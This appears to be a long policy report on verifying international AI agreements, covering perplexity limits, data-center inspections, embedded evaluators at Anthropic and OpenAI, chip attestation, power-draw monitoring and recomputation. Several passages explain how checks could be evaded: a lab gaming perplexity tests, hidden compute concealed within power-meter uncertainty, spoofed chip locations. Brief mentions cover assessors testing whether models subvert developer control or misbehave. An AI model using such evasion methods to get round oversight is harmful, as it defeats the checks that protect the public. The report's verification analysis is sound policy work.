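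$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8. Pachocki expected further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, but he did not say where the first limit should be. On November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and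 its president, Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits. Their post did not specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's own scores. He welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for success at tasks. In his figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Kaplan also warned that limiting only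 pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Historical evidence supports his objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, so a limit might at most halve the pace of progress. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, whose weights are secret.

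An outsider checking a perplexity limit would first need a common test. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so their scores are not comparable. They also divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300. The average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second model looks much closer to a limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raises this problem and reports that OpenAI staff thought it easy to correct. One way to correct it would be to divide the total loss by the number of characters.

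Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to score badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expected that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. It might leave out training data that resembled the test. The outsider would therefore want to keep the test text secret and run it on the raw model, before reinforcement learning. Companies rarely release models in that form. The outsider could run the test without copying the weights, but would need good evidence that the test had used the real model.

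The company might also have a stronger model that it had not mentioned. To rule this out, the outsider would need to know about every large training run, which requires the same accounts as a cap on computation. The outsider would also have to run further tests after reinforcement learning. A capability limit therefore needs more access than a cap. Kaplan mentions evaluators who work inside the companies, but an American company that accepts an American evaluator takes a much smaller risk than it would by letting Chinese officials test its unreleased models.

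### Banning a military use

Satellites may eventually show an AI-guided weapon on a test range, but they cannot show whether an army uses a language model to choose targets. Records from large data centers would not settle the question either, because an army can run a copy of an existing model on a dozen or so chips at a base that an agreement on large clusters would not cover.

Baker and colleagues include some military limits among the rules that states could check by identifying models, data and code. Such checks might work for a ban on training models for a particular military purpose, because the training data could reveal that purpose. They would work much less well if soldiers gave military instructions to an ordinary commercial model. To detect that, inspectors would have to see the instructions, which would often be secret for reasons unrelated to the ban.

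Governments can still make such promises without inspection. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side got a right to check the other's compliance. Checking would require access to the other's nuclear command system, which is probably the last thing either would grant.

### How much certainty is enough?

For every rule, governments have to decide how many violations they are willing to miss. Statistics can be used to calculate how many checks a given chance of detection requires, but not to decide what chance is adequate. Raising the chance of finding a misreported rack from 95 to 99 percent, for example, would mean checking 459 racks instead of 300.

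The same was true of the three inspections a year that Moscow offered in early 1963 and the seven that Washington wanted. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. As an invented example, suppose that 50 tremors a year might have been nuclear tests, that five of them were, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have given them a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better. But whether 28 percent was enough depended on how much a few secret tests would matter, and how that risk compared with the danger of letting the other side's inspectors into the country.

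Opponents of an agreement can use real technical doubts to keep raising the standard for verification. For example, a state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents of a test ban could assume this would be easy, while supporters could stress how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide everything else. Both sides had a technical case. Daley expects similar disputes over AI about how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon they must detect it, and how to count a run that several companies share.

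### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that the disputes about spying and about adequate certainty feed each other:

- The host fears that compliance data will reveal other things, so it restricts the data.
- The other side becomes less sure that the host is complying.
- Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
- Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

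AI can help outsiders learn more from the same data, and faster. OpenAI's perplexity scores give some idea of how much very little data can reveal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the scores of 13 models to calculate that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. A foreign government that received such scores only to check compliance with a limit could make the same calculation.

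But better monitoring tools make agreement harder only if they improve spying more than they improve detection. In the invented example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors needed to raise the chance of detection by 0.5, and the deal failed if this gave them a military gain above 0.9. Suppose the gain is 0.8 and a new tool lets inspectors reach the same chance of detection with half the data. If each piece of data now reveals 1.5 times as much about other matters, the gain falls to 0.6, further below the limit. If it reveals three times as much, the gain rises to 1.2 and the deal fails.

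Satellites usually help because they reduce how much information inspectors have to collect, and a host is exposed to them whether or not it signs an agreement. But Daley notes that even narrow compliance data can reveal a company's plans when a rival combines them with satellite images, power use and hiring records, so better outside information can also make compliance data more sensitive.

There is some historical reason for optimism about the loop. At Votkinsk, experts resolved the Soviet worries about the X-ray machine in five days. That problem was much easier to contain because it involved a single machine that measured one part of a missile. Nuclear testing is less encouraging. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing methods later used in the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Better seismology reduced the need for visits, but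 when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents there still cited tests too small to detect.

Daley proposes to slow the loop by letting the host check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test the methods together, in much shorter cycles than the seismologists had, before they settle their negotiating positions. Limits on storage would be particularly useful because a future AI system cannot analyze data that the monitors have deleted. The host would still need proof of the deletion, and no agreement can stop intelligence agencies from using what they learn elsewhere. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has yet done so for a whole monitoring system that a hostile state is trying to exploit.

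## How could human inspectors be admitted without seeing the secrets?

Inspectors can delete the data they collect, but they can't be made to forget what they see, such as a diagram on a whiteboard. A host can keep inspectors away from its secrets, as the Soviet Union did when it kept the Americans outside the fence at Votkinsk. Or it can let people it trusts see nearly everything and restrict what they publish, as AI companies have begun to do with outside evaluators. American companies are unlikely to trust Chinese officials that far, so inspections between rivals would have to rely mostly on keeping the secrets out of sight.

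### Moving secret work to other buildings

The simplest way to protect military work from inspectors is to do it at sites they don't visit. Under a 2006 understanding with the United States, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, some of them still under construction, to IAEA inspectors. The other eight stayed closed, along with its weapons facilities. This kept inspectors away from the weapons program, but it also meant they could not check whether the closed reactors were making plutonium for bombs. Critics argued that the deal made it easier for India to produce that plutonium, because it could import fuel for the open reactors and save its own uranium for the closed ones.

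A state could likewise carry out a forbidden training run in a building it had exempted from inspection. An agreement could reduce this risk by limiting the electricity supply of exempt buildings. At the efficiency of Google's Omaha site, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than nine years in a military building limited to one megawatt, but only about six months in one with 20 megawatts. Inspectors could read a meter on the incoming cable without going inside. They would also have to watch for generators, and the parties would have to lower the limit as chips became more efficient. The harder problem is that an army that relies on AI would probably want much more than one megawatt.

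Separate sites also cost more, because users who share a site rarely all need it at once. Suppose a company and a government agency each need 100 megawatts at their busiest, but 140 megawatts is enough for both together. Separate sites would need 200 megawatts, and the extra 60 would cost about $2.3 billion at Omaha's rate of roughly $38 million per megawatt. That is a lot for one agency but only about 0.3 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on clusters in 2026.

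A building that does only military work is also easier to target. When a government declares which data centers are civilian, it helps its rival identify the military ones. It could put the exempt computers on existing military bases, which a rival presumably already treats as targets. Mixing military work with hospitals' and banks' computing might deter some attacks, but only by putting civilian services at risk.

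A company could separate its own work in a similar way, training models in one building and serving customers in another. Inspectors looking for training runs would then have less reason to go near customers' data. But the company could no longer use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night.

### Checking the walls and the wiring

A state gives the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility, and inspectors compare it with the actual building. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, they used laser scanners to record the pipework in rooms that would later be too radioactive to enter.

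Inspectors could look for hidden rooms in a data center by comparing inside and outside measurements and by following the power and cooling lines. A secret room full of AI chips would need thick cables and a lot of cooling, which are harder to hide than a door. The best time to look is before the chips arrive, when the building contains no models or customers' data. Inspectors would still learn the layout, which could help an attacker. To limit that risk, the host might keep the drawings in a reading room on site and let inspectors take away only a list of discrepancies.

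However, many large data centers are already running, and inspectors cannot see inside finished walls. In the 1980s, American investigators found that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. A concrete column in a data center might similarly hide a fiber-optic cable to the building next door, though it would be too small to hide thousands of chips.

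An agreement could limit how operators cable their chips together instead of what they run on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but only a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but it would make training a model across groups hard because the chips would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

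If the outside connection carries one gigabit per second and an update uses two bytes for each of a trillion weights, one exchange takes about 4.4 hours. Data transfer alone would then take five years in a training run with 10,000 exchanges. One group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Inspectors could check the bandwidth limit by looking at cables and switches, without seeing any code.

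The limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train with fewer exchanges. Researchers have already trained smaller models by letting each group work alone for many steps between exchanges. If a developer could do this for a hundred steps at a time, the five years would shrink to less than three weeks. The limit also constrains reinforcement learning less, because much of the computation is the model writing answers, which separate groups can do almost independently. Because the limit also prevents permitted training, it suits sites that only serve customers.

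### Cameras, seals and equipment

OpenAI's *Security Measures* already provide for supervised visits, requiring visitors to identify themselves, sign in and follow escort procedures. Guards and cameras operate around the clock, and the company logs everyone who enters or leaves. Apart from the inspector's employer, a treaty inspector's escorted visit to a data hall would not be very unusual.

Seals are less practical on working machines than on idle ones. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 95 unexpected interruptions a day. Not all of these require opening a rack, but technicians would still break seals so often that a broken seal would be weak evidence of tampering. Cameras work better during repairs because they show what the technicians took out and put back. The host can point them at the rack doors and exits and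 away from screens.

Camera recordings also reveal staff movements and work patterns, so a host might insist on keeping them at the site. Iran's nuclear program shows the danger of this arrangement. In February 2021 Iran let some IAEA cameras keep running but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. Iran never handed them over, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. A safe that opens only with a key from each side would stop either one from secretly reading or altering the recordings, but the host could still refuse to open it or take it away.

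Inspectors' own equipment could also leak secrets. A tablet might record radio signals inside the building and carry data out. Keeping the equipment at the site reduces this risk, but the inspectors then have to make sure nobody tampers with it between visits. They could store it in a cabinet with two seals, one from the inspectors and one from the host. Paper forms with boxes for rack numbers and chip counts would leave little room for other notes.

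### Questions without recruitment

Inspectors would find little to count in an AI laboratory's offices, but they could overhear a lot. If they need to know what a training run was for, the host could let them interview the relevant employees in a room near the entrance, away from desks and whiteboards.

Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews partly because a government could stop whistleblowers from contacting inspectors. If inspectors interview many employees chosen at random, an interview does not mark anyone as an informer. But a private conversation also gives a foreign intelligence officer a chance to recruit the employee. The host could send a lawyer to listen, but the lawyer might also scare off a real whistleblower. United Nations inspectors had this problem in Iraq in the winter of 2002–2003. They had the right to interview scientists in private, but many scientists insisted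 on bringing a witness or a tape recorder.

Limiting interviews to a list of agreed questions would be a reasonable compromise. An inspector might ask whether anyone had told a technician to move a rack without recording it, but not which customer used the rack. Pairing inspectors of different nationalities would make it harder for either to recruit the employee as a spy during the interview, but not afterwards, since both would know the employee's name. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well people involved in a violation can lie, so a short list of questions known in advance would probably catch few people who had prepared their lies.

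### An imagined visit

Suppose an agreement requires the United States and China to register their AI chips and declare large training runs. Six inspectors from a jointly run technical body visit an American data center with 10,000 registered racks. The site and its details are invented.

On Monday at 8 a.m., the company learns that the inspectors will arrive in 24 hours. Cameras already cover the halls, so the company cannot remove racks unseen. But it can log off its screens, wipe the whiteboards and stop any computing job, so the visit will reveal almost nothing about what the chips were doing on Monday morning.

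The inspectors arrive on Tuesday, leave their phones and watches in lockers, and check that their seal on the equipment cabinet is unbroken. In the reading room they compare the current floor plan with the one from the last visit and notice a new partition in the third hall. The drawings stay in the room, but the inspectors learn the building's layout in some detail, and the company has to accept that they will remember part of what they saw.

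The inspectors then choose 300 racks at random, which gives them a 95 percent chance of catching the company if it has misreported 1 percent of the racks. An escort accompanies each pair of inspectors and opens the racks. The inspectors count the chips and read their serial numbers through a screen that hides the network ports and customers' labels. At five minutes a rack, three pairs need a little over eight hours. They learn whether the sampled racks match the register, but not who uses them or how the network works. If the agreement also limited wiring, the company would have to uncover the ports and reveal more.

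The new partition hides a small room. The company says it contains communications equipment for a government customer and refuses to open it. Shrouds and locked doors can hide violations, so the inspectors ask for other evidence. They measure the room from outside, confirm that only one power cable enters it, and find that the cable can supply at most 40 kilowatts. At Omaha's efficiency, that is enough for about 34 H100s, which would take more than 200 years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The inspectors can therefore rule out a large cluster without learning what is in the room.

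This method would fail for a rule about small-scale computing. Thirty-four H100s are more than enough to run a copy of a trillion-weight model, so if the agreement banned a particular military use of AI, the whole violation could take place inside the locked room.

On Wednesday the inspectors ask eight technicians the agreed questions. They then go through their notes with the company, which can ask them to delete anything irrelevant to the agreement. The inspectors can record that a deletion took place and object if they think it hides something important. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar final step. Within 24 hours of finishing, inspectors show the host their preliminary findings and copies of the material they are taking away.

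Both governments receive a one-page report with three findings: 299 of the 300 racks matched the register; the other had four fewer chips than declared because of a repair; and the company kept one room closed but showed that the room's power supply was too small for a large cluster. The report does not include the floor plan, the serial numbers, the technicians' names or any information about what the registered chips had been computing.

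### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies already give some outsiders much more access than the imagined inspectors had. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators from other organizations "ongoing, employee-like access". The next month, the company announced that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

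Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but it cannot reveal the redacted information.

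METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. For this study it could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

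Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR studied the risk from misbehaving AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This was probably partly because an evaluator can often describe an agent's misbehavior without revealing how the company built the agent, whereas the evidence on how fast a company is progressing is itself a trade secret.

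The study of Anthropic's research also suggests that inspectors would be unable to answer some questions even if the host hid nothing. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A treaty limiting the speed of AI research would therefore be hard to verify even with unlimited access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

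In September, Sam Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, set narrower terms for four organizations. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Further terms on reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports, with employees' statements only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently |
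| **Goodfire** | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some lessons for the public |
| **METR** | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| **Transluce** | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | A public report that leaves out results on models OpenAI uses only internally |

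According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and has the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the program, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

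Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is spending only six weeks at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty body could similarly send both governments a short report and show the full version only to a small group that both had approved.

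Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

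Her criticism is fair if the purpose is to find problems the company has missed. For an agreement between rivals, it matters more that OpenAI set these limits for assessors it chose itself. It would presumably set tighter ones for a foreign government's inspectors.

Being paid by the lab can also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR and Transluce took no payment for their work at Anthropic and OpenAI, apart from free computing. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

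### Government testers, the White House accord and European law

Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, usually under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude before it came out. The testers, like anyone checking a perplexity limit, do not need a copy of the weights, but they rely on the company to give them the right model and to disclose any others.

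On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's limited program could plausibly satisfy the accord. If he is right, the accord requires much less than employee-like access.

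The European Union can legally require AI companies to cooperate. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can request access through the company's software interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

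This is stronger than a voluntary audit but narrower than an arms inspection. Article 92 covers examining a model and does not mention counting chips or searching a data center for undeclared ones. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which rival governments would worry about most. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, which gives it little influence over a military laboratory with nothing to sell there.

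Laws can also require developers to explain their procedures without requiring them to admit inspectors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with a California transparency law, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Inspectors can check a developer's conduct against its published procedures, but publication alone doesn't show that the developer followed them.

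### Why a rival's inspector is different

Evaluators like METR have strong reasons to keep a company's secrets, because they work under legally enforceable agreements and an evaluator known for leaks would lose its access everywhere. They also train their staff to be careful. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), an evaluator's description of its own rules, lists six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules mainly prevent accidental leaks in conversation or through computer systems, although limiting who knows a secret also makes deliberate theft harder.

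A rival state's inspector could take the same secrets home and be rewarded for it. Treaties usually give inspectors some legal immunity, so the host might only be able to expel an inspector it would otherwise prosecute. Ordinary screening would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, for example, bar suppliers from using staff located in countries under comprehensive American sanctions, and let OpenAI request security checks. A background check can reveal a criminal record or a false identity, but it would add little about the loyalty of an inspector who openly works for a foreign government.

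The existing programs are therefore good evidence that outsiders can work inside a laboratory for months and publish something useful, but poor evidence that a company would accept inspectors it did not choose. The company can also end them easily. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the people they evaluate. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, though METR can still embarrass the company by reporting what it was not allowed to see.

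A treaty would make access harder to withdraw, since expelling inspectors would at least warn the other side, but it would not make the inspectors more trustworthy. An international body could hire people from neutral countries and ban them from working for an AI company for some years afterwards. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations teams in Iraq, so a careful host would still want to keep its model weights, code and customers' data where no inspector could see them.

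## Can a computation be checked without revealing the model?

If no inspector may see a company's weights, code or customers' data, most proposals would have a device or a cryptographic method examine them and report only an agreed result, much like the information barriers for nuclear warheads. For AI, the result might be "this training run stayed within the declared limit". Ideally, the other government would learn nothing else about the model, the customers or the company's methods.

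According to Baker and colleagues, checking declared computing requires evidence that the declared models came from the declared training and that they have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. Undeclared computing requires separate evidence, because a device attached to a known chip cannot find a hidden data center.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Once complete, each layer could provide meaningful evidence by itself, so the whole system would not fail if one layer did.

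| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Security features in chips** | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Simple versions are common, but technical problems remain and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| **Network taps** | A jointly vetted device copies traffic between chips and compares it with the declared work | Some versions could go on existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware around the chip |
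| **Analog sensors** | Instruments such as power meters indicate how much work to expect, and a trusted cluster checks whether the declared work explains it | Sensors could go on existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| **Whistleblower programs** | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, but the effect depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Staff interviews** | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents, but the effect depends on how well people lie |
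| **National intelligence** | Each state spies on the other | Already in use, but other states find the results hard to check |

The layers are somewhat less independent than they appear in the table. For example, taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyze their data, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of these solutions. Engineers have since tested some.

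### Signed statements from chips

In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A check of a training run could work like this:

- Both sides approve a program that counts the operations in a run.
- When the chip starts, it calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the software it is loading.
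- The checker sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash and the operation count.
- The checker confirms the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and reads the count.

The checker receives perhaps a few hundred bytes from each chip and never handles the weights. Calculating a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second.

A related feature, called Confidential Computing on Nvidia's chips, runs programs in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using such areas to test models. Both sides would approve the test program, the company would load its model, and only the score would come out. The checker could also compare hashes to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine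 AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not establish from public documents and ordinary access to the models that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated.

With attestation, the checker has to trust the chip's designer and factory, and to believe that nobody has extracted the private key. This trust is hard to justify when the host is a hostile government that owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips are secure enough against such an opponent. More secure chips would help, but states would then have to replace the old ones or keep them switched off.

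### Is checking a chip's location a first step?

Nvidia already uses attestation to check where some of its chips are. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require the tool at non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, but did not say when the requirement would start.

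Location checks of this kind time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance in kilometers is at most

$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}=100\,t$$

An answer within one millisecond means that the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. Network delays make the estimate rougher. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so the method cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. Nvidia says that the attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

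A location accurate to within twenty miles is usually enough to show which country a chip is in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stated purpose for the tool is to combat "smuggling and diversion". But the location does not show who is using the chip, because a customer can rent it from another continent. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 that extends export restrictions to this kind of remote use.

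Location checks would therefore be a useful first step towards an international register of chips. They would do little to enforce a limit on training, since a chip can start a forbidden run without moving. Chinese officials also have little reason to see the checks as neutral, because the American government can use the data in audits of an American company's customers. If they come to associate attestation with export controls, they may be more reluctant to accept it in a treaty.

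### Watching chips from outside

A separate device is easier to add to existing chips. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips it communicates with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

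The host would have reason to worry about such a device because it sits next to the weights and can disconnect the chip. Some designs would destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. A rival that gained control of many of these devices could shut down a country's data centers. For tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

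Power meters are simpler and give the inspecting side no control over the chip. They also have an advantage over attestation because their readings do not pass through hardware that the host controls. But they measure energy, and the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the voltage and the data, so different amounts of computing can produce the same reading.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much difference this makes. They assumed a perfect meter and a host that had truthfully declared part of its work, and asked how much extra computing the meter could fail to rule out. They call the answer $\beta$ and express it as a fraction of the machine's capacity. If energy were the only constraint, it would be

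$$\beta=h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\text{max}}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling, and $C_{\text{max}}$ is the machine's capacity. Hidden work is therefore easier to conceal when there is more declared work, or more uncertainty about how much energy that work should use. The researchers also accounted for how much extra work would fit on the machine.

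Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16. The fraction can exceed 1 because it counts capacity in the declared number format, and chips can do more operations per second in some others. The 1.16 figure is a deliberately cautious upper bound, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of capacity. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

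The bound fell sharply, to 0.059, when the checker could rerun the declared work and the host accepted the tightest restrictions. But if the same fraction applied to Google's Omaha site, the meter still could not rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations lasting about 14 weeks.

Sensors may do better at recognizing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a GPU's power cable and recorded its current for 23.4 hours during idle time, training and inference (running a finished model for users). Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idle time and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short windows of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all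 188 episodes of training mixed with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is tolerable for a single chip, but the same rate at a site with 199,000 chips would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. A real system would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. This seems feasible, because a large training run uses thousands of chips and most false alarms would presumably be scattered.

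The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of declared idle time, so somebody would notice that mistake. But a contaminated recording could make the monitor miss training unnoticed, so both sides would need to supervise the recording.

### Rerunning random samples

In recomputation, a checker repeats part of the declared work and sees whether the result matches. For a training run, the host regularly saves the weights, the next batches of data, the code and the random numbers the run will use. It gives the checker only a hash of each record, which reveals essentially nothing but prevents the host from changing the record later. The checker then picks some records at random, and the host brings them to a facility that both sides trust. A cluster there reruns those stretches of training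 and compares the results with the next saved weights, and the only information that leaves the facility is whether they match.

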